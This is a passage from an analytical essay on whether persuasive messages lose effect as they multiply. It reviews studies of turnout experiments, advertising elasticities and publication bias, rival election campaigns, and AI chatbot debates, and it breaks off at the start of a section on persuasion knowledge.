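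The best evidence on crowding comes from a larger set of experiments. Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, reanalysed 240 American field experiments that tried to get people to vote. They counted an election as high-salience if it was a general election for Congress, including presidential years, and as low-salience otherwise. Every tactic they could compare had a smaller average effect in the high-salience elections, by 33 to 76 per cent. Their estimates for the main tactics, in percentage points of turnout, were:

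| Tactic | Low-salience elections | High-salience elections | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing (people reached) | 4.58 | 3.05 | 33% |
| Calls by volunteers (people reached) | 3.62 | 2.28 | 37% |
| Calls by paid callers (people reached) | 1.66 | 0.74 | 55% |
| Mail using social pressure (everyone assigned) | 2.45 | 1.38 | 44% |
| Other mail (everyone assigned) | 0.46 | 0.28 | 39% |
| Cold texts (everyone assigned) | 0.58 | 0.22 | 62% |

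Some of these comparisons rest on very little evidence. There were only ten experiments with cold texts, and the margins of error for canvassing overlap widely. The pattern is still believable because it appears for such different tactics.

Mann and Haenschen give two explanations. The first is that several organisations may knock on the same door in a big election, so the experiment measures what the third knock adds to the first two. The second is that people who stay at home in a big election are less interested in politics than those who skip a small one, and harder to persuade to vote. The meta-analysis cannot separate the two explanations. Only the first involves messages weakening one another, so the 33 to 76 per cent range probably overstates that effect.

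Scarce attention cannot explain all of the loss either. The figures for canvassing and live calls are estimates for people who answered the door or the phone, and even they responded less in big elections. An earlier visitor may already have persuaded some of them to vote. In that case the later canvasser adds little, but the total effect of all the canvassing has not fallen. Campaigns for opposing candidates differ because each wants to undo what the other has done.

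Calling also achieves less when fewer people pick up the phone. Mann and Haenschen cite a fall in telephone contact from 36 per cent in 1997 to 6 per cent in 2018, a figure from research on response rates in telephone surveys. If a paid call always raises turnout by 0.74 points among people who answer, the gain per person called is 0.27 points at a 36 per cent contact rate and 0.04 at 6 per cent. The gain falls to a sixth even though the call is just as persuasive to those who answer. The volume of unwanted calls is surely part of the reason people stopped answering, though mobile phones and call-screening also made calls easier to ignore.

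Messages that people want can still have an effect in a crowded channel. In the same meta-analysis, texts from organisations that recipients had agreed to hear from raised turnout in high-salience elections by 0.68 points on average, about three times the figure for cold texts. These recipients may have been more willing to vote in the first place, so the difference may not be due to consent alone. But *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Voter Turnout* also found large effects from texts sent by friends during the 2018 midterms, when campaigns were sending hundreds of millions of texts.

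## Has advertising become less effective as it has spread?

Since about 1960, researchers have published estimates of how much advertising adds to sales. People have come to see far more advertising over that time, so if messages become less effective as they multiply, the estimates should have fallen. They fell by almost half between the two best-known reviews, but the early estimates may have been much too high.

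### What an elasticity measures

Most of these estimates are advertising elasticities. Suppose that a brand's sales $S$ depend on its advertising $A$ according to

$$S = kA^{0.1}$$

where $k$ is a constant. The elasticity is then 0.1 at every level of advertising, so one per cent more advertising always brings about 0.1 per cent more sales. Doubling the advertising multiplies sales by $2^{0.1}$, or 1.07, a gain of 7 per cent. The marginal effect is $0.1kA^{-0.9}$, so after the doubling, the next unit of advertising yields $2^{-0.9}$, or about 54 per cent, of what it did before. If advertising grows tenfold, the next unit yields about 13 per cent.

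An elasticity could therefore stay the same for fifty years while each advertisement came to produce far fewer extra sales. It can also rise while each advertisement produces as many extra sales as before. For example, a bakery might sell 1,000 loaves a week without advertising and one more loaf for each advertisement it runs. Its elasticity would be 50/1,050, or about 0.05, with 50 advertisements and 100/1,100, or about 0.09, with 100.

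So a stable elasticity would neither refute nor support the saturation argument, since diminishing returns to a brand's own advertising are not a cross effect. If elasticities fell over time as markets became more crowded, that would point to a negative cross effect, like the drop in the detergent elasticity in Chicago when rivals were on air.

### The apparent decline

Assmus, Farley and Lehmann (1984), in *How Advertising Affects Sales*, pooled 128 estimates, mostly for mature American products, and found a mean short-term elasticity of 0.22. The standard deviation was 0.26, so the estimates differed from one another by more than the size of the average. Advertising also goes on selling after the period in which it appears, and they estimated that about 47 per cent of its effect carries over from each period to the next. Adding up all the later periods gives

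$$\frac{0.221}{1 - 0.468} \approx 0.415$$

as the long-term elasticity, which later researchers quote as 0.41.

Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch (2011), in *How Well Does Advertising Work?*, repeated the analysis with 751 short-term and 402 long-term estimates. The mean elasticities were 0.12 in the short term and 0.24 in the long term, a little over half the earlier figures, and they reported that elasticities had declined over time.

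An earlier version of this research, the three researchers' 2009 working paper *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity*, instead describes the average elasticity in its abstract as "relatively stable" between 1964 and 2004. That version used 872 short-term estimates and found the same mean of 0.12. Both descriptions could be accurate if later studies covered more of the products and media for which advertising works well, because the unadjusted average could then hold steady while the elasticity for any given kind of product fell. Still, the reported decline is weak evidence that advertising became less effective over those four decades, because it appears only in the later version.

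The drop from 0.22 to 0.12 could also come from a change in what researchers studied. According to the working paper, elasticities are higher for durable goods than for consumables, for new products than for mature ones, and for television than for print. They are also higher in yearly data than in quarterly or daily data, because a "short-term" effect in yearly data includes all the sales an advertisement produces that year, while in daily data it includes only that day's sales. As companies began to keep more frequent records, measured short-term elasticities would have fallen even if advertisements had worked as well as before.

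A few large estimates also raise these averages considerably. The median in the 2011 review was 0.05, less than half the mean, so a few unusually high elasticities in the older studies could account for much of the difference.

### Correcting for publication bias

In *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) argue that the older averages are too high mainly because of publication bias. Researchers and journal reviewers expect advertising to increase sales, so when a study finds no effect or a negative one, they may suspect a mistake and try another model, or leave the result out.

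This kind of selection creates a link between the size of estimates and their precision. An estimate usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have thrown it off. A study with a standard error of 0.01 needs an elasticity of only about 0.02 to reach significance, but one with a standard error of 0.05 needs about 0.10. If only significant results get reported, the imprecise studies will report the largest effects, whatever the true effect is. Without selection, and if the studies are otherwise alike, precision and size should be unrelated.

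Korkames and his co-authors therefore fitted a line through the estimates,

$$y_i = b_0 + b_1\,SE_i + e_i$$

where $y_i$ is the elasticity from estimate $i$, $SE_i$ is its standard error and $e_i$ is what remains unexplained. The slope $b_1$ shows how much larger the estimates get as they become less precise. The intercept $b_0$ is the elasticity that the line predicts for a perfectly precise study, with a standard error of zero, and it serves as the corrected average.

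The meta-analysis covered 538 estimates from 40 studies, of which 496 were short-term. For the short-term estimates, the slope of reported elasticity against standard error was 1.90. With an average of 0.0008 after correcting for bias, the line predicts that a study with a standard error of 0.05 will report an elasticity of about 0.096, nearly all of it bias. According to the meta-analysis, the slope would be 2.34 if advertising had no effect and researchers reported only significant positive results.

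The averages shrink in steps as the method changes:

| Method | Short-term elasticity | Long-term elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average, allowing for real differences between studies | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Average weighted strictly by precision | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| The same, corrected for publication bias | 0.0008 | 0.03 |

Neither figure in the last row differs significantly from zero. At an elasticity of 0.0008, a brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 0.06 per cent more in the short term, and at 0.03 it would eventually sell about 2 per cent more.

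Most of the short-term fall happens when the researchers start giving more weight to precise estimates, before they correct for publication bias. Under the strictest weighting, an estimate with a tenth of another's standard error counts a hundred times as much, so a few studies with huge datasets could dominate the result. As a check, the researchers dropped the most precise estimates from one of their fuller models, and its results barely changed.

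A relation between the size and precision of estimates can also arise without selective reporting. Yearly data contain few observations, which makes estimates imprecise, and they also produce higher elasticities because they capture more of advertising's effect. To account for this, Korkames and colleagues added 25 characteristics of the studies to the model, including whether the data were yearly, and in one version they compared only estimates from within the same study. The slope stayed between 1.42 and 1.75. They also found more statistically significant results than the average effect and the standard errors could explain. That test doesn't depend on a relation between size and precision, so it is good evidence that selection took place.

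How much to subtract is less certain. When they averaged only the estimates from studies large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect, the short-term elasticity was 0.02 and the long-term elasticity was 0.05, which was significantly above zero. Their preferred model gives elasticities from 0.003 to 0.10, depending on the product, the medium and the type of data. The 0.0008 estimate is best read as the low end of what the evidence allows, but even 0.02 is a small fraction of the averages reported in 1984 and 2011.

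If the correction is roughly right, advertising never had an elasticity of 0.22, so the historical test cannot show a decline from that level. The small effects of today's advertising would then show that it was always difficult to sell more by advertising more, much as the near-zero effects of campaign contact may show that voters were always hard to persuade.

### Did better methods cause the whole decline?

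Korkames and colleagues attribute the decline in published averages largely to better methods of meta-analysis. This explains why their own figures are so much lower than those of other reviews, but it doesn't explain the drop from 0.22 in the 1984 review to 0.12 in the 2011 review. By their own account, none of the reviews before theirs weighted estimates by precision or corrected for publication bias.

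Changes in the quality of the underlying studies might explain the drop in the average reported elasticity. If selection adds about 1.9 times the standard error to a typical estimate, a fall of about 0.05 in the average standard error would lower the average reported elasticity by 0.10. Larger datasets could have reduced the standard error that much even if advertising stayed just as effective. Differences in which studies the reviewers included could also explain the drop, as could a real decline in advertising's effectiveness.

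Korkames and colleagues report some evidence against a real loss of effectiveness. The elasticities in the underlying studies have, if anything, been rising by 0.00004 a year, which they say may amount to 0.02 over the 50-year history of the research. But 50 times 0.00004 is 0.002, so either the total should have been 0.002 or the yearly figure should have been 0.0004. A rise of 0.002 is negligible beside the simple average of 0.09, although it is more than twice their corrected short-term average. It gives no sign of a decline, but it is far too small to support the claim in their abstract that advertising has become more effective.

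They also say that a rise would fit with the strength of internet advertising, the newest medium. In their preferred model, the elasticity for internet advertising is 0.05 above that of the baseline media, compared with 0.004 for television. But the ranking depends on the model and the sample. In a simpler version of the model, television is well ahead, at 0.09 above the baseline compared with 0.01 for the internet, and in a wider sample of 1,096 estimates television is slightly ahead.

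Internet advertising could be the most effective kind even if saturation is real, because advertisers move their money when a medium stops being profitable. If each new medium began with an elasticity of 0.08 and lost half of it over twenty years as more advertisers used it, the average across all advertising could still stay level for a century, provided advertisers kept moving to newer media. A test for saturation would have to follow one medium from its early days, and novelty can easily confuse that comparison, as the early banner advertisements show.

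Studies of film and video game advertising provide better evidence on timing. Schöndeling, Burmester and colleagues (2023), in *Marvelous advertising returns?*, collected 290 elasticities from 59 studies, using data from 1960 to 2017. The mean was 0.33, or 0.20 after they adjusted for differences in method. They found no steady decline over time, although they had expected one. Elasticities were lower, however, in data from 2006 onwards, the year Twitter launched and Facebook opened to the general public.

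They had predicted this drop because clutter makes a trailer harder to notice and because social media let people find out what other viewers thought. In the second case, the audience notices the trailer as much as before but no longer has to rely on it to judge the film. Only clutter fits the idea that persuasive messages make one another harder to notice. Advertising was already multiplying before 2006, so the lack of a steady decline before then is a problem for this idea.

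Two weaknesses in the study are also reasons to doubt that film advertising is as powerful as the mean of 0.33 implies. Schöndeling and colleagues weighted each elasticity by its size relative to its standard error, which gives the most influence to the results that selection would favour. They also argued that publication bias could not have created their average, because it would take 12,951 findings of zero to make it insignificant. Korkames and colleagues count this type of calculation among the discredited methods that marketing researchers still use. Neither problem obviously creates a drop in 2006.

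### Television advertising for 288 brands

Researchers can avoid publication bias by estimating the effect of advertising for many brands with one method and reporting every result. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) did this for 288 brands of packaged goods sold in American shops. They assumed that a fixed fraction of an advertisement's effect carries over from each week to the next, so their elasticity estimates cover later sales as well as immediate ones. If the fraction were 0.9, about a third of the effect would remain after ten weeks.

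Shapiro and colleagues used the way companies buy television time to separate the effect of advertising from other reasons for high sales. Companies buy up to 80 per cent of this time well in advance, often in bulk, and pick up leftover slots when they are cheap. A brand may therefore get more advertising in one city than another, or in one week than the next, for reasons that have little to do with local demand. The researchers compared sales across these differences, after allowing for prices, seasons, national trends and lasting differences between shops. As a check, they also compared counties on either side of a border between two television markets.

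The mean elasticity was 0.023 and the median 0.014. Two thirds of the estimates were not statistically different from zero. Earlier meta-analyses had put the average long-run elasticity above 0.15, so a brand that relied on them would have expected at least six times the effect from extra advertising. The new mean is close to the 0.03 that Korkames and colleagues reached by a very different method, correcting older studies.

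This result can also be compared with experiments from the 1980s. Shapiro and colleagues cite a summary by Lodish and others (1995) of tests on 141 brands between 1982 and 1988, in which researchers randomly varied the television advertising that different households received. The average elasticity for established products was 0.05. Shapiro and colleagues think it almost certain that nobody selected these results for their size or significance.

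The fall from 0.05 to 0.023 is the most believable sign of a real decline in this literature, because both figures come from packaged goods on American television and neither depends on which results journals chose to publish. But these are only two estimates, they cover different brands, and each test in the 1980s included at most about 3,000 households, too few to measure small effects well. Commercials may also have become easier to avoid by the later period, for reasons unrelated to how many there were. If the decline was real, a one per cent increase in advertising raised sales by less than 0.03 of a percentage point less than it had before.

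### Could targeting hide a decline?

Companies try to advertise where and when people are already inclined to buy. A sunscreen maker, for example, advertises in July, when it would sell a lot anyway. A researcher who simply compares July with January will credit the advertising with sales caused by the weather. Shapiro and colleagues designed their study to address this problem, but many studies in the meta-analyses had weaker controls for it.

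If companies became better at predicting demand, the error would have grown over time. For example, if the true elasticity fell from 0.05 to 0.02 while the upward bias from targeting rose from 0.01 to 0.04, the measured elasticity would stay at 0.06 and hide the decline. Internet advertising is particularly prone to this error because advertisers can target people who have just searched for the product. Shapiro and colleagues mention research that found online advertising to be ineffective, whereas Korkames and colleagues report a high elasticity for it.

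Changes in research methods can make advertising seem to have become less effective when it hasn't. Korkames and colleagues found that studies reported smaller effects when they accounted for competitors or for a company's other marketing. As more researchers accounted for these factors, measured elasticities would have fallen even if people's responses to advertising stayed the same.

Targeting can also increase the actual effect of advertising. If a company stops showing nappy advertisements to people without babies, each remaining advertisement will sell more on average. This gain could cancel a loss from crowding and leave the elasticity unchanged. Researchers would need to remove the gain from their figures to test whether messages weaken one another, but they would include it to measure how much influence advertisers have. The saturation argument holds only if the loss from crowding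 is larger than persuaders' gain from better technology, and a flat elasticity would suggest that the two had roughly balanced.

The television study includes the advertising of up to three competitors for each brand, but it cannot determine how much crowding there was. It treats competitors' advertising as a separate influence on the brand's sales and gives each brand one advertising elasticity for all levels of competition. It can therefore show whether rivals' commercials reduce a brand's sales, but not whether they change the percentage by which sales respond to the brand's own commercials.

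### Why companies keep paying

Companies in the United States spent $256 billion on advertising in 2019, including $66 billion on television. Their continued spending does not by itself show that advertising works.

A hypothetical brand has $100 million in yearly sales, spends $4 million on advertising, and earns 30 cents on each extra dollar of sales. Increasing its advertising by one per cent costs $40,000. With an elasticity of 0.15, the increase brings in $150,000 of sales and $45,000 of profit, so the company gains $5,000. With an elasticity of 0.023, it brings in $23,000 of sales and $6,900 of profit, so the company loses $33,100. A company's spending therefore can't show that its advertising is effective enough to be worthwhile, because we need to know the elasticity to judge whether the spending is sensible.

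Shapiro and colleagues found that for more than 80 per cent of the brands they studied, the last advertising bought in a typical week cost more than it earned. Only about a third of the brands made more profit with their whole advertising schedule than they would have made with no advertising. The estimates are uncertain enough that advertising may be worthwhile for more of the brands, particularly if they cut back a little.

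Korkames and colleagues are more charitable to advertisers, suggesting that companies with long experience may already be near the best level of advertising, where a small change would make little difference to profit. They warn against inferring that advertising has no effect, because the studies cover ordinary changes in budgets and cannot be used to predict the effect of drastic ones. A brand could have a tiny elasticity at its current budget and still lose many customers over the years if it stopped advertising.

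Shapiro and colleagues, drawing on conversations with managers, suggest several reasons why overspending might persist. Marketing managers may endanger their own careers if their research shows that the advertising loses money. Improving a campaign takes effort that the company may not reward. Managers may also honestly overestimate what advertising does, because their analysts mistake high demand for the effect of a campaign or because they trust published averages that publication bias has inflated.

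Spending would be a poor guide to advertising's effectiveness even if every manager were well informed. When advertisements get cheaper, a sensible company buys more of them until the last one only just pays for itself. Each advertisement may then do less than before while the budget stays the same or grows. A company may also advertise mainly because its competitors do. If each brand's commercials win customers from the others, none can safely stop, and all may keep spending large sums while their market shares stay roughly the same.

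## Do rival persuaders cancel each other out?

If every brand advertises more and market shares stay the same, the advertising may have had little effect, or each brand may have won as many customers from its rivals as it lost to them. The same ambiguity arises when political campaigns or AI systems argue on opposite sides.

### A model of a contest

Suppose that A and B compete for the same audience. A puts in effort $a$ and B puts in effort $b$, where effort means the number of messages, adjusted for their quality. In the model of a contest that economists most often use, A wins the share

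$$s = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

and the marginal effect of A's effort is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a} = \frac{b}{(a+b)^2}$$

| A's effort | B's effort | A's share | Marginal effect of A's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.025 |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 0.008 |
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 0.083 |

If a new technology raises both efforts from 1 to 10, A's share stays at 50 per cent and its marginal effect falls from 0.25 to 0.025. Someone who tested A's messages before and after would find them only a tenth as effective. But A would still have to keep up its effort, because if it went back to 1 while B stayed at 10, its share would drop to 9 per cent.

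The fall from 0.25 to 0.025 looks like a negative cross effect, with each side's messages weakening the other's, but it isn't quite that. When A's effort is 10, its marginal effect is 0.008 if B's effort is 1 and 0.025 if B's effort is 10, so B's extra messages triple the value of A's next one. When A's effort is 1, the same increase by B cuts A's marginal effect from 0.25 to 0.083. In general, the cross effect is

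$$\frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial a\,\partial b} = \frac{a-b}{(a+b)^3}$$

which is positive for whoever is ahead and negative for whoever is behind. A persuader with 91 per cent of the audience has hardly anyone left to win, until a rival takes some of those people away. So competition does not by itself make everybody's messages weaker, as premise 3 of the saturation argument requires.

The model has an obvious fault: it divides the whole audience between A and B, so a single message from A would win everybody if B stayed silent. One remedy is to add a weight for people who stay unmoved. With a weight of 8, A's share becomes $a/(a+b+8)$. If both efforts rise from 1 to 10, each side's share rises from 10 to 36 per cent, and the unmoved share falls from 80 to 29 per cent. A poll that reported only the gap between A and B would show zero both times, although the total share persuaded by either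 side rose from 20 to 71 per cent.

With this change, evenly matched rivals do weaken each other's messages. The numerator of the cross-effect formula becomes $a-b-8$, which is negative unless A leads by 8 or more.

An even balance between rival persuaders is more reassuring for some decisions than for others. If 30,000 voters switch in each direction, the same candidate wins. But if one chatbot persuades 30,000 people to get vaccinated and another persuades 30,000 to refuse, the vaccination rate is unchanged and the people who refused are still at risk.

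Opinion can also change a lot without the average changing. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, ran two online experiments on the Ukraine war and immigration policy. In the first, talking to an AI chatbot reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effect was still there a month later. If two opposing camps move toward the middle by the same amount, polarisation falls but the average opinion stays the same.

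### Election campaigns

American presidential campaigns are a good place to look for rival persuaders offsetting each other, because both sides spend heavily and the results are public. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a television market border, much as Shapiro and colleagues did for packaged goods. Because of broadcasting rules, residents of such counties can see very different numbers of political commercials even if the counties are otherwise alike.

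In the campaigns from 2004 to 2012, the total amount of political advertising had almost no effect on how many people voted. But a one-standard-deviation increase in one party's advertising advantage raised its advantage in vote share by about half a percentage point. We would expect this if rival ads offset each other, because the result would then depend mainly on the difference between the two sides' advertising.

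Turnout may have stayed flat because some effects offset each other. In an earlier version of their paper, which covered only 2004 and 2008, Spenkuch and Toniatti concluded that advertising worked largely by changing who voted. If A's commercials bring out A's supporters and keep some of B's at home, total turnout can stay level even though many people change whether they vote.

In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied elections from 2000 to 2018 for offices from president down to state treasurer. They compared counties across television market borders and, separately, compared how votes changed in places where advertising had changed by different amounts. Advertising affected votes at every level, but much more in races for lower offices than in presidential ones.

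They agree with Spenkuch and Toniatti that an imbalance in advertising shifts votes, but disagree about why. Their evidence suggests that commercials mostly change what voters think of the candidates and do little to raise turnout, according to The New Republic's *Do political ads even work*, which interviewed two of them.

The larger effects in lesser races fit the contest model, because a commercial for a state treasurer candidate may be the only thing a voter hears about the race. However, Vavreck and her co-authors emphasise that voters know less about these candidates to begin with. The two explanations overlap, since a lack of rival messages would leave voters knowing little, but voters could also know little because they don't care who the treasurer is.

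Experiments on individual voters measure the effect of one campaign's contact, not whether rival campaigns cancel each other out. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported an average effect of zero across 40 earlier field experiments and again across nine of their own. Opposing messages don't explain this result, because in a randomised experiment the other campaign's messages reach the treatment and control groups alike and so drop out of the comparison.

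Rival messages could still be responsible indirectly, through crowding. Kalla and Broockman found persuasive effects when campaigns contacted people long before election day and measured the results immediately, but those effects faded. This pattern would make sense if the contact came before the rival campaign had got going, but it would fit equally well if people forgot what the canvasser had told them.

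Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested the crowding explanation more directly in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020). Week after week during the 2016 presidential campaign, they tested real advertisements, 49 in all, in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. On average, seeing an advertisement changed people's ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and their voting intentions by less than one percentage point.

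Coppock and his co-authors found that presidential commercials had similarly small effects in battleground and other states, in the primaries and the general election, and early and late in the campaign. If rival advertising weakened each commercial, commercials should have worked better early in the year and outside the battleground states, where the campaigns advertised much less. The finding is therefore strong evidence against crowding as the main reason why presidential advertisements do so little. The contrast between states isn't perfect, because people in states with little advertising had also heard plenty about Clinton and Trump from the news. The evidence also concerns persuasion, whereas the drop that Mann and Haenschen found in big elections concerned turnout.

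Another test is to remove both sides' advertisements at once. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Hunt Allcott and others, 2025) reports an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks before the election, a randomly chosen part of each group saw no political advertisements in their feeds. This had no detectable effect on their turnout, political knowledge, ratings of the candidates or how polarised they were.

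If strong advertisements for rival candidates cancelled each other out, removing them all could also leave candidate ratings unchanged. But the researchers found that most presidential advertisements went to the party's own supporters, so the typical Democrat's feed was tilted toward Biden and the typical Republican's toward Trump. Removing powerful advertisements should therefore have moved Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, but the researchers found no detectable effect in either party. The most common purpose of the advertisements was to raise money, which may partly explain this, although removing them had no detectable effect on donations either.

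Both sides in American presidential campaigns therefore seem to send weak messages in enormous and fairly equal numbers. These messages offset each other, which helps keep the result even, but this does not explain why a single commercial has so little effect.

### A cross effect measured in the street

Unlike these American studies, *The Effects of Political Advertising* (Esteban Casanelles, 2023) measures how one campaign's messages change the effect of another's, using outdoor advertising in Spain. Spanish law requires the authorities to allocate advertising locations to parties at random, so a neighbourhood may get many of one party's advertisements and few of another's. The study links each voting district to the advertisements in and around it, which residents were likely to see often during the two-week campaign.

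Esteban Casanelles (2020) reports that a party's own advertisements raised its vote share. They worked less well where parties with distant platforms advertised more, and better where parties with similar platforms did. One left-wing party's posters, for example, may remind people of problems that all the left-wing parties promise to solve.

The saturation argument depends on messages generally weakening one another, but the Spanish result supports this only for conflicting messages. That result also suggests that if every group on one side of a question began to use persuasive AI, each might make the others' messages more effective.

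### Strong and weak arguments

In the contest model, a persuader can make up for bad messages by sending more of them. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, a 2007 paper by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, gives reasons to doubt this. Chong and Druckman studied framing, which means presenting an issue so that one consideration stands out. For instance, a rally by an extremist group can be presented as a matter of free speech or of public safety. The researchers showed participants different combinations of frames about such a rally and about limits on urban growth, then asked for their opinions.

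The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it, and competition changed the effects of frames without eliminating them. According to the summary in *Lost Before Translation* (2026), strong frames beat weak ones when the two competed, but had no such advantage when people encountered only one frame. This suggests that a weak frame can persuade people if they don't also encounter a stronger one.

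*Lost Before Translation* reports a similar pattern when AI systems pass political material on to one another. Competition from other frames reduced the survival of weak frames by 15 percentage points and of strong frames by only 3. The difference between those losses could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The experiment also measured what AI systems pass on, so it is weak evidence about what people come to believe.

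If quality matters this much, two campaigns with equal budgets won't necessarily cancel out. Competition should move opinion toward the campaign with the stronger case, which would be more useful than leaving opinion unchanged.

### Two chatbots on opposite sides

Researchers have begun to test how people respond to two opposed AI persuaders in the same session, mainly to learn whether people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do by judging a debate between two of them. Because the questions have correct answers, the experiments can show whether opposed persuaders merely offset each other or help people find the truth.

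Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people through an online survey platform, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. In each session, a participant judged whether a factual claim about the disease was true or false, both before and after seeing arguments from the model GPT-4o. In some sessions, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question both. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time.

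The proportion of correct answers rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 sessions with two opposing chatbots, and went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 sessions with one. People changed their answers in about a quarter of the sessions with two chatbots, compared with more than a third of the sessions with one, so opposition reduced the chatbots' influence but did not cancel it out. A larger share of the changes were toward the correct answer when there were two chatbots.

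The protection was greatest for people who had been right to begin with. Among participants with mainstream views who first gave the right answer, about 60 per cent ended up wrong when a lone chatbot argued for the wrong answer, compared with only about 13 per cent when a second chatbot defended the right one. The gains were less certain for sceptical participants, who improved by 7 points after hearing two chatbots and by 5 after hearing one. The difference in their final accuracy could have been due to chance.

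*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew much about. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged only one question. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among people who dealt with a single chatbot.

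That rise is weaker evidence for the truth's advantage than it looks. Accuracy among people who read debates started well below 50 per cent, so it would have risen to 50 even if the two chatbots had split them evenly, as the contest model implies for equal efforts. With about a hundred people in each experiment, chance could shift the result by ten points either way, so 57.6 per cent is consistent with an even split. When Carro and colleagues pooled these participants with others who had read debates before discussing them in groups, 61.3 per cent of the combined group answered correctly after the debate. That makes an even split less likely, and together with the larger Covid-19 study it suggests that the truth has a modest advantage.

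Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges and found that reading both sides can move them further toward what they already believe, while their overall accuracy barely changes. They gave some copies of a model a true background belief and others a false one. In one set-up, reading both sides raised the first group's accuracy from 91.2 to 97.1 per cent and lowered the second group's from 10.9 to 3.9 per cent. The sceptical people in the Covid-19 study, by contrast, did not move further toward their existing beliefs.

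Two copies of the same model may not be evenly matched either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue more convincingly for the side they would choose themselves. In the election experiment with chatbots for Harris and Trump, the Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters by almost four points, while the Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by a little over two, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Each person talked to only one chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of hearing both. But if each chatbot had talked to the same number of opponents, Harris would have gained more support than Trump.

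All of these experiments with two chatbots also showed both sides to the same person, gave each side equal space and paid the person to pay attention. These conditions are often missing in everyday life.

### When people hear only one side

During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. In *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared places with and without NTV's signal. They estimated that access to NTV lowered the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points.

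In places without NTV, national television news was one-sided, and a single rival channel changed the result by much more than any imbalance in American presidential advertising. Some of the difference must come from the setting. The government party was only a few months old, so few voters can have been firmly loyal to it, and people who watch a news channel every evening are exposed to much more persuasion than people who see a few commercials.

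People can also receive a one-sided flow in a country with plenty of rival media, if they don't use those rivals. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu studied the American channel Fox News. People watch a channel more when it has a low number on their cable system, and these numbers had little to do with local politics. Among people who watched Fox for an extra two and a half minutes a week because of its channel number, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 percentage points.

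Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how people choose channels and how the channels change their views. It implies that without Fox News the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The second figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Still, rival messages can offset each other only if they reach the same people. Fox's viewers could have switched to CNN or MSNBC, but those channels did not cancel Fox's effect on people who preferred not to watch them.

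Unequal access to technology creates a similar problem. In the simple contest model, a persuader who gets a tool that multiplies effort by ten goes from 50 to 91 per cent, and falls back to 50 once the rival has it too. A lead of a few months may be enough to win an election or pass a law. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, expect that the most capable systems could go to companies, campaigns and states that are already powerful. They also think cheap persuasion might help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, making some contests more even. Even with equal access, the companies that supply the AI could favour one side through their choice of which positions it can argue for.

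Campaigns with equal budgets can still differ in skill. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved people's views 4.6 points further than elite human debaters did, so a campaign that relied on people could lose to one that used AI. Better targeting can also give one side an advantage. In one state, the canvassing group Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters were persuadable. According to Kalla and Broockman's summary of their research, this won the group 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters from polls and intuition would have. An opponent without that knowledge could knock on just as many doors and still not cancel the effect.

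Many attempts at persuasion have no organised opponent. When a company lobbies for an obscure change to a regulation, the people who would lose a few pounds each have little reason to pay for a campaign against it. Charities compete for the same donors, but few campaign against giving to other charities. A swindler's victim rarely hears from anyone arguing the other side. A relative or a bank may object eventually, but by then the victim may already have sent the money. Private conversations with a chatbot make opposition even harder, because rivals can't answer claims they don't know about.

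## Do audiences learn to resist persuasion?

When no rival can answer a persuader, people have only their own wariness to protect them. If experience makes them warier, persuasion in general could become less effective. For example, a homeowner who has lost money to a dishonest roofer may distrust the next person who comes to the door, even if that person sells broadband. This would be a true cross effect and, unlike offsetting, could happen without a rival persuader.

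### Persuasion knowledge

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people use persuasion knowledge, their understanding of persuaders' motives and tactics, to cope with the next attempt to persuade them.

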